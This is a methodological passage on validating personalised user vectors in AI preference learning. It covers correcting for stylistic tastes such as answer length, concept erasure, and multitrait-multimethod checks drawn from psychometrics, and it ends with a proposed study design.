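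### Removing a taste for length from a correlation

These corrections target habits of answering, but researchers can correct for a taste in text the same way. Suppose the traditional answers in the pairs used to learn the user vectors tended to be longer. Researchers compute a tradition score from each person's vector and find that it correlates at 0.40 with the person's tradition score on a value survey. People's taste for length correlates at 0.60 with the vector score and at 0.50 with the survey score, so the 0.40 correlation may partly reflect taste for length.

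The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what a straight-line relationship with a third can account for. Writing V for the vector score, S for the survey score and L for the taste for length, it is

r(V, S given L) = (r_VS − r_VL × r_SL) / √((1 − r_VL²)(1 − r_SL²))
= (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75)
≈ 0.14

The taste for length would by itself produce about 0.30 of the original 0.40. If length is only a nuisance variable, the vectors contain much less information about tradition than the original figure indicated.

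This calculation assumes that the researchers measured the taste for length perfectly. Random error weakens both of its correlations, so the formula subtracts too little. If the measure has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation of 0.60 shrinks to 0.42 and the one of 0.50 shrinks to 0.35. The partial correlation is then

(0.40 − 0.42 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.18)(1 − 0.125)) ≈ 0.30

The researchers would report that most of the relationship survives the correction, when most of it was due to length.

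| Reliability of the length measure | Correlation left after the correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.39 |

The last row uses the reliability implied by Chen, Zheng and Zhu's simulations of individual length weights in PRISM. Controlling for a weight estimated from about six conversations would barely change the correlation. A paper could therefore truthfully report that it had controlled for each user's taste for length, even though it had removed almost none of the effect of that taste.

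Researchers who know the reliability can correct the two weakened correlations by dividing each by the square root of the reliability before applying the formula, but this also magnifies sampling error. With 500 people and a reliability of 0.08, the corrected correlations would have standard errors of about 0.15, which is too large for estimates of 0.60 and 0.50 to give a useful answer. Collecting more choices from each person is a better remedy.

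### When a value causes the taste

The opposite mistake is to remove too much. Two different sets of causes could produce the correlations in this example.

- **A common cause.** Older people may be more traditional and also more willing to read long answers. Age affects tradition, which affects the survey score. Age separately affects the taste for length, which affects the vector score because the traditional answers were longer.
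- **A value behind the taste.** Traditional people may like long answers because it takes space to explain where a custom comes from. Tradition affects the survey score directly. It also affects the taste for length, which in turn affects the vector score.

In both cases, tradition may also affect the vector score directly, rather than through length. If there is a common cause, the corrected figure of 0.14 reflects that direct effect, and the rest of the original correlation is misleading. If the value causes the taste, the whole 0.40 comes from tradition, and the correction discards most of it. The three correlations are identical in the two cases, so no calculation from them alone can show which is right.

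Even if the value causes the taste, the uncorrected correlation can mislead a developer. It would show that the vector contains information about who is traditional, but an assistant that used the vector would mostly write longer answers for those people rather than give them more traditional advice. Anyone who wants to know what the assistant will do differently should therefore look at the smaller, corrected correlation.

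Psychologists disagree about whether response style is error. If it is not, centering value scores may discard real information, because it removes each person's mean rating. Borg and Bardi studied 54,673 adults in 29 countries from the 2012 European Social Survey. They suggest that people who rate many values as important may really be guided more by values. If so, a person's mean rating should predict a sense of purpose.

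| | Original scores | Centered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and having a sense of direction in life | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Benevolence and having a sense of direction in life | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Tradition and good health | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Tradition and being religious | 0.33 | 0.30 |

People's mean ratings correlated at 0.22 with a sense of direction, and centering removed much of the relationship between that outcome and individual values. Mean ratings correlated at only 0.11 with being religious, and centering changed that outcome's relationships with individual values little. Centering also forces some correlations to be negative, as the health figures show. The ten values' correlations with health add up to 0.80 before centering and −0.06 after. Borg and Bardi conclude that routinely discarding people's mean ratings is "premature".

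One weakness in their evidence is that some of the well-being questions asked people how much they agreed with positive statements about themselves, so a habit of agreeing could raise both those answers and the mean ratings. Mean ratings correlated at 0.21 and 0.24 with those questions, but also at 0.17 with having energy and 0.14 with good health, which people rated on scales without "agree" or "disagree". A habit of agreeing therefore can't easily explain all of these correlations, although a general habit of giving favorable ratings might.

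Centering scores sometimes makes little difference. *On being better than average in values* reports very similar results with original and centered scores. Reporting both is an easy check that researchers could also apply to user vectors.

### Refitting the user vector

Correcting a correlation leaves the vector itself unchanged, so an assistant would still use it as before. To remove stylistic taste from the vector, researchers could proceed in four steps:

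1. Write pairs of responses with the same claims, advice and stance that differ only in features such as length or formatting. Estimate each user's stylistic taste, t_u, from their choices between these.
2. Add that taste to the preference model for the user's ordinary choices, as a covariate whose weight is already fixed.
3. Refit the user vector w_u, which now has to explain only what the user's stylistic taste does not.
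4. Test the new vector on choices between responses that express different values.

In the second and third steps, the model for ordinary choices is

P(user u prefers y₁) = σ(w_u · d + t_u · s + α_u p)

As before, d is the difference between the responses on the base reward functions. The variable s is their difference in measured style features, and p is 1 if y₁ is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The coefficient α_u measures the user's habit of favoring one side.

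This would separate users A and B, who made identical choices when the traditional answer was always one point shorter. Each picked it 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. On pairs with equal content, A's choices would show a weight of 2 on brevity, and B's would show a weight of 0. Brevity would then account for all of the score difference for A and none of it for B, so their refitted weights on tradition would be 0 and 2. An ordinary fit gave both users weights near 1 on both tradition and brevity.

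If the first step underestimates A's taste for brevity as 1, the refitted vector compensates with a weight of 1 on tradition. Part of A's taste in style then looks like a value, which is the same error as in the partial correlation. The first step therefore needs plenty of data.

Fradkin and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how many choices a user would have to make. In their data, the weight on length has a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, and one standard deviation of length is roughly a threefold difference. If each pair has two versions of the same answer, one three times as long as the other, measuring a user's taste for length would take about 46 choices for a reliability of 0.5 and about 185 for 0.8. Formatting tastes that vary more across users, such as those for tables and emoji, would take fewer. Most people will not make 185 of these choices, so developers might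 have to combine each user's choices with what they know about users in general.

The last step should compare three models: one shared by all users, one that adds each user's stylistic taste, and one that also adds the refitted vector. The improvement from the second to the third is what the vector contributes beyond style. If the test responses are also equally long and similarly formatted, the comparison can detect a value's direct influence on choices even if that value also causes a taste for length. This avoids much of the over-correction problem.

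### Style control and concept erasure

Arena's style control also adds style features to a preference model, but for a different purpose. It estimates each chatbot's strength, m, while holding style constant:

P(chatbot A beats chatbot B) = σ(m_A − m_B + γ · s)

Because the weights γ are the same for all voters, this removes only the average taste in style, which is enough for a ranking. User vectors fitted with the same γ would still reflect how each person's taste in style differs from the average.

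Linear concept erasure instead edits the embeddings of the responses. In its simplest form, a researcher finds the direction c in which embeddings vary with length, scales c to have a length of 1, and subtracts each embedding's component along it:

e′ = e − (e · c)c

If c is the direction of the covariance between the embeddings and length, the edited embeddings have no linear correlation with length on the responses used to find c. A reward that is a weighted sum of the edited embeddings' coordinates can therefore no longer favor long answers on those responses. A more complicated reward model, such as the one in variational preference learning, might still recover length from nonlinear patterns in the embeddings.

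Erasure doesn't require estimating each user's taste. But it changes only the responses, and users have already made their choices under the influence of length. Suppose the researcher uses pairs with equal content to find the direction for brevity, and erases only that. Tradition is then the only difference left between the answers that users A and B compared. Since A picked the traditional answer 88 percent of the time, the model gives A a weight of 2 on tradition, the same as B, and A's taste for short answers now looks entirely like a value.

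If the researcher finds the direction from the ordinary pairs instead, erasing brevity also erases tradition, because the two always vary together there. B's real attachment to tradition then disappears along with A's taste. The same can happen with any two concepts that a model represents in nearly the same way. Eldagla and colleagues' directions for "values" and "safety" are almost identical, so erasing one would remove 96 percent of the squared length of the other. Erasure is therefore safer on data in which style and values vary independently, where an ordinary preference model would also have less trouble.

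Researchers have tried parts of the four-step procedure. Fradkin and colleagues let the weights on style features differ between users, but they did not fit a vector to any voter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each user's weights on style features, but they used PRISM's ordinary responses, which differed in content as well as style. No published study appears to have measured users' stylistic tastes on pairs with equal content, refitted their vectors with those tastes held fixed, and tested the refitted vectors on choices about values.

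## Checking user vectors with several traits and several methods

After removing a person's stylistic taste from a user vector, researchers still need to show that what remains is a value. This requires a second measure of the value that has as little as possible in common with the vector. The two measures should agree with each other better than either agrees with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this idea into a standard procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

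The procedure is necessary because every score mixes a trait with the method that measures it. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and the honesty ratings at only 0.12 with a test of honesty. The children may have been rating how much they liked each other, and a researcher who had only the ratings could not have detected this.

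### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske expect good measures to meet four criteria:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
2. That correlation is higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
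4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity. In a made-up example by Campbell and Fiske, trait A correlates at 0.57 with itself across two methods. It correlates with trait B at 0.51 when one method measures both, but at 0.22 when different methods do. The drop from 0.51 to 0.22 indicates how much the shared method contributes. Campbell and Fiske found that real measures rarely met all four criteria.

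The table also contains each measure's reliability. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, with methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. If two vectors learned from separate batches of a person's choices agree, the vector is reliable, but it could still be measuring the wrong thing.

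When two methods disagree about a trait, it may be that neither measures it, that only one does, or that the trait is actually several distinct traits. Even when the methods agree, a study can show that a tradition score differs from a brevity score, but not that it differs from traits nobody measured.

### An invented matrix

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 people complete a survey about how much they value tradition and how much they like short answers. Researchers also compute a tradition score and a brevity score from each person's user vector. Bold type marks the entries for the same trait measured both ways.

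| | Surveyed tradition | Surveyed brevity | Vector tradition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed brevity | 0.10 | | |
| Vector tradition score | **0.15** | 0.30 | |
| Vector brevity score | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.60 |

The vector's tradition score correlates at 0.15 with surveyed tradition and at 0.30 with surveyed brevity, so it predicts who likes short answers better than it predicts who is traditional. A researcher who looked only at tradition could miss this and report a success, because with 400 people a correlation of 0.15 is statistically significant (p = 0.003). The two measures of brevity correlate at 0.50, well above the 0.30 and 0.10 between different traits measured by different methods.

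Neither trait meets all the criteria, because the two vector scores correlate at 0.60, which is higher than both figures in bold. In the survey, people who like short answers are hardly more traditional than anyone else, so most of that correlation probably comes from the vector. This could happen if, as with users A and B, the traditional answer was usually the shorter one in the pairs used to learn the vectors.

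This overlap can also explain why the tradition score is related to surveyed brevity. Their correlation of 0.30 is exactly 0.60 times 0.50, so the partial correlation is zero when the vector's brevity score is held constant.

Noise in the vector cannot explain why the correlation is lower for tradition (0.15) than for brevity (0.30), because it would weaken both by the same factor. Noise in the survey could explain the gap, but only if the questions about tradition were a quarter as reliable as those about brevity, such as 0.2 compared with 0.8.

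The example cannot show whether the traits relate in the same pattern under both methods, because with two traits each method gives only one correlation between traits. Comparing patterns requires at least three traits.

### Separating trait from method with factor models

Ordinary correlations mix real differences between people with measurement error, and a large table is hard to judge by eye. Later researchers therefore modeled each score as a sum of three parts. For trait i measured by method k,

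score = λ_ik T_i + γ_ik M_k + error

Here T_i is the person's level on the trait, M_k is the method's effect on that person's scores, and the loadings λ and γ measure how strongly each affects this score. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (2013) calls this one of the two most famous factor models for such data. If the trait, method effect and error are uncorrelated, and the trait, method effect and score each have a variance of one, the squared loadings are the shares of the score's variance due to the trait and the method. For a vector's tradition score with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.7, 4 percent of the variance would come from tradition, 49 percent from the method and the remaining 47 percent from error.

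Computers often cannot fit this model. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1991), Marsh and Bailey tried it on 255 tables from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. It gave a proper solution for only 24 percent of the real tables and 22 percent of the simulated ones. In the other cases, the calculation did not converge or produced impossible values such as negative variances. Failures were most common for small tables with small samples.

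A table with two traits and two methods is too small to estimate the model. Four measures give six correlations, but the model has ten unknowns: eight loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods.

One alternative drops the method factors and lets the errors of scores from the same method correlate. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions with this version for 99 percent of the real tables and 96 percent of the simulated ones. But it mixes method effects with random error, which can make scores look less reliable than they are. It also assumes that different methods have nothing in common, which may be false when several of them use language models.

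Eid, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, keeps the method factors but uses one fewer than there are methods. Researchers choose one method as the standard, such as the survey. The model then predicts the scores from every other method from the survey, and whatever the survey cannot predict, apart from random error, counts as an effect of the other method:

vector score = μ + λ × surveyed trait + γ × M_vector + error

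The constant μ is an intercept, and "surveyed trait" means the survey score without measurement error. M_vector is what remains after the prediction, so it cannot correlate with the surveyed trait, and the variance again divides into shares. If the invented measures contained no error, the survey would account for 25 percent of the variance in the vector's brevity score (0.50 squared) and 2 percent in its tradition score.

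Eid proves that the model has a unique solution with three traits and three methods, but it needs further restrictions with two of each. The results also depend on which method is used as the standard. When Eid reanalyzed ratings of 80 managers, the model fitted better with the managers' own ratings as the standard than with ratings by their supervisors or subordinates. If a survey were the standard, anything true about a user that the vector captures but the survey misses would count as a method effect.

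Eid also assumes that a method affects all traits through a single factor. Under this assumption, if a person's vector overstates tradition relative to the survey, it must overstate every other trait too. The assumption would fail for a vector that mixes tradition with brevity but measures other traits well.

Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) suspect in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* that some failures arise because researchers fit a model that does not match their design. They distinguish interchangeable methods, such as raters picked at random from a group, from structurally different ones. A survey and a user vector are structurally different methods.

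*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about which model is best. It recommends returning to the original table, with two improvements. First, researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, so they can estimate correlations free of measurement error. Second, they test the criteria statistically, for example by checking whether the average same-trait correlation exceeds the average correlation between different traits. This approach suits user vectors, which are very noisy, and doesn't require choosing one method as the standard.

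### What the matrix has shown about language models

The best-known early use tested the personalities that models express. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44. They varied the instructions and the short biography the model was told to adopt, to get 1,250 sets of answers. They required the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait to exceed that trait's correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

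Serapio-García and colleagues showed that some models answered two questionnaires consistently while playing the same character. Both questionnaires relied on self-report, so a model's habits in answering questionnaires could explain part of the agreement. They also found that telling a model to have a certain personality changed the social media posts it wrote, which is better evidence because it involves behavior, but they did not validate a measure of a user.

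*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) profiled 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts per user, each from a different community. It scored every post on 26 traits, including ten values such as tradition and security, with two methods. One method counted words using established dictionaries, and the other had GPT-4o look for psychological patterns. In both, GPT-4o then used the results to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, ranging from 0.01 to 0.12. Correlations between different traits were similarly low.

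Harry and colleagues argue that the methods capture the same traits but are calibrated differently, citing an average correlation of 0.71 between the two methods' 26 scores within a single post. But a difference in calibration cannot explain the correlation of 0.06, because adding a constant to one method's scores or rescaling them leaves a correlation unchanged. The 0.71 may reflect what most profiles have in common. If both methods rate nearly everyone higher on benevolence than on power, a person's two profiles will look alike even when the methods disagree about who is more benevolent. Comparing one person's profile with a stranger's would show how much of the 0.71 is specific to the person.

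They also report that 26 to 28 percent of the variance lies between people and the rest between one person's posts. They acknowledge that this estimate includes sampling error, so the share between people may be much smaller. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the researchers used the variance of people's averages directly, the share between people would appear to be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent, even if people did not differ at all.

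Both methods found more neuroticism in posts from communities about depression and suicide, so the scores contain real information about communities. The study had no user surveys or human ratings, so it did not validate either method as a measure of individuals.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) included an independent check, but for models instead of users. Twenty-five models rated themselves on 300 statements about their behavior, 30 times each. Their answers formed five traits (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity), each with a reliability of at least 0.93. A panel of three language models then rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing, and 151 people rated 300 of those samples.

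The human raters and the panel agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The highest correlation was for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The study therefore gives some support to the ratings of behavior and very little to the self-reports, even though the self-reports were highly reliable.

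The results for responsiveness are a reason to be cautious about language-model judges. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). A researcher who had used only the panel would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Tests of what models can do have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Some benchmarks agreed more with others that shared their format than with others that tested the same ability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A vector score labeled "tradition" could likewise measure something else.

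### Concept vectors and the models that write them

To check whether a user vector reflects tradition, researchers might compare the user's reward direction with a concept vector, a direction in embedding space that represents an idea. Eldagla and colleagues made concept vectors by having a language model write responses that were high and low in a concept, then subtracting the average embedding of the low responses from that of the high ones. They did this twice for each of six concepts, using the same prompts but a different model each time.

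| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.67 |

The differences come from which model wrote the examples, which Campbell and Fiske call method variance, rather than from random error. When the researchers split each model's examples in half and made a vector from each half, the cosines between the halves were 0.85 to 0.99, so each model's vectors are reliable. For repetition, however, the two models' vectors point in partly opposite directions, even though both sets of examples looked correct when the researchers read them. The two vectors could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same user likes repetition.

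Repetition also lowers the average, which is 0.85 for the other five concepts. None of the six is a value, so we don't know how well two models' vectors for a value such as tradition would agree. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples or averaging over several models.

### A design for user vectors

Nobody appears to have applied the full matrix to learned user vectors. Such a study could measure two values, tradition and intellectual honesty, and two tastes in style, brevity and cautious wording. Campbell and Fiske advise including some traits that should be unrelated. Tradition and brevity have no obvious connection, so a strong correlation between them would suggest a fault in the measures. Honesty and cautious wording are a harder test, because a person may like caveats because they care about honesty.

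Each person would provide four kinds of evidence about every trait:

- **Survey.** People answer questions about their attachment to tradition, how much it matters to them that an assistant admits what it does not know, and how they like answers to be written.
- **Free text.** People describe advice they found good or bad and explain why. Human coders who have seen none of the other data score each description on all four traits.
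- **Controlled pairs.** People choose between responses that differ in one trait and match on the other three.
- **User vector.** Researchers learn a vector from the person's ordinary choices on other prompts, using base reward functions learned from other people.

The vector score for tradition should use the user's whole reward function, because single coordinates have no fixed meaning. Researchers could take a standard set of response pairs that differ only in tradition and compute

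tradition score of user u = average of [r_u(traditional response) − r_u(secular response)]

Several people and several language models should write these pairs, so that the score does not depend on one writer's idea of tradition. The pairs should also differ from the controlled pairs that participants judge.

Differences in the scale of users' rewards can also make the vector's scores correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to values or taste. A user who makes few mistakes when choosing between responses gets larger rewards overall, and so larger scores on everything that most people like. Dividing each score by the spread of that user's rewards over a common set of responses would remove most of this effect, though the result would be unstable for users whose rewards barely vary.

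Participants would do everything twice, a few weeks apart, with new prompts the second time. Researchers would learn a second vector from the new choices alone. Without these repeats, they couldn't tell whether a low correlation between vector and survey came from an unreliable vector.

Measuring four traits with four methods gives 16 scores per person and 120 correlations between scores. Of these, 24 compare the same trait across methods, 24 compare different traits within a method, and 72 compare different traits across methods. A study with about 350 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Showing that one correlation is higher than another would usually take more people.

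### What each position predicts

| Position | Vector scores for values | Vector scores for stylistic tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors capture values | Agree with other measures of the same value, and less with measures of taste | May or may not agree with other measures |
| Vectors capture taste in style | Agree with measures of taste better than with measures of the value | Agree with other measures of the same taste |
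| Vectors hold little about the individual | Correlate with almost nothing, including a second vector for the same person | The same |
| Style and values cannot be separated | Honesty scores correlate about as strongly with measures of cautious wording as with measures of honesty | Cautious-wording scores correlate about as strongly with measures of honesty |

The invented matrix fits the view that vectors capture taste in style, because the tradition score is more closely related to the survey's measure of brevity than to its measure of tradition.

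Distinguishing this view from the view that style and values are inseparable requires correlations that don't involve the vector. Suppose the vector's honesty score correlates strongly with the survey's score for cautious wording. If the survey's honesty score correlates just as strongly with cautious wording in the free text, people themselves seem to combine the two. If the overlap appears only in correlations with the vector, the likely cause is that honest answers also used more cautious wording in the pairs used to learn the vector.

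If vectors hold little about the individual, their reliability should be low, while the survey, free text and controlled pairs should still agree with one another. If a vector agreed well with a second vector but with nothing else, it could instead reflect a lasting habit, such as picking the response on the right, or a taste that the study did not measure. Campbell and Fiske recognize that a response habit can be an unwanted method effect for one researcher and a trait of interest for another.

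If the other three methods disagree with one another about tradition, the vector's failure to match the survey is only weak evidence about the vector. The positions could also be right about different traits. A vector might capture brevity as a taste and tradition as a value, but fail to separate honesty from cautious wording.

### Shared text and imperfect surveys

The four methods are not fully independent. Controlled pairs and the user vector both rely on choices between written responses, so agreement between them is closer to a measure of reliability than agreement between the vector and a survey would be. If a language model wrote the pairs or scored the free text, it might also share assumptions with the reward model.

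Campbell and Fiske offer a partial remedy. Overlap between two methods tends to raise all the correlations between them, so researchers can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the rest. But this doesn't help if the methods share a mistake about one trait. If the model that scores the free text and the reward model both treat formal prose as a sign of tradition, only the correlation for tradition will rise, and it will look like evidence of validity.

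Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, found a related problem in conversations about depression. Between 69 and 97 percent of models' correct predictions about symptoms lacked sufficient evidence in the conversation, according to a reference built from other models' judgments. They also found that high agreement among those other models did not mean they had judged independently. A model could similarly infer from someone's age or country that they are traditional, and agree with the survey without having found any evidence of the person's own values. Human coders can stereotype too, so researchers should remove such details from the text before anyone scores it.

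Surveys of values also have faults. People may describe the values they would like to have, and their ratings are affected by answering habits, which researchers can partly correct for. A harder problem is that the surveys cover life in general, while a user vector reflects what someone wants from an assistant. For example, a devout person might want secular information from a chatbot and take questions of faith to a priest.

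This person's survey and vector would disagree even if both were accurate. The controlled pairs would help explain why. If the person's choices in those pairs match the vector but not the survey, the vector has captured what the person wants from an assistant but not tradition as a value held across situations. A developer should not describe it as a measure of that value.
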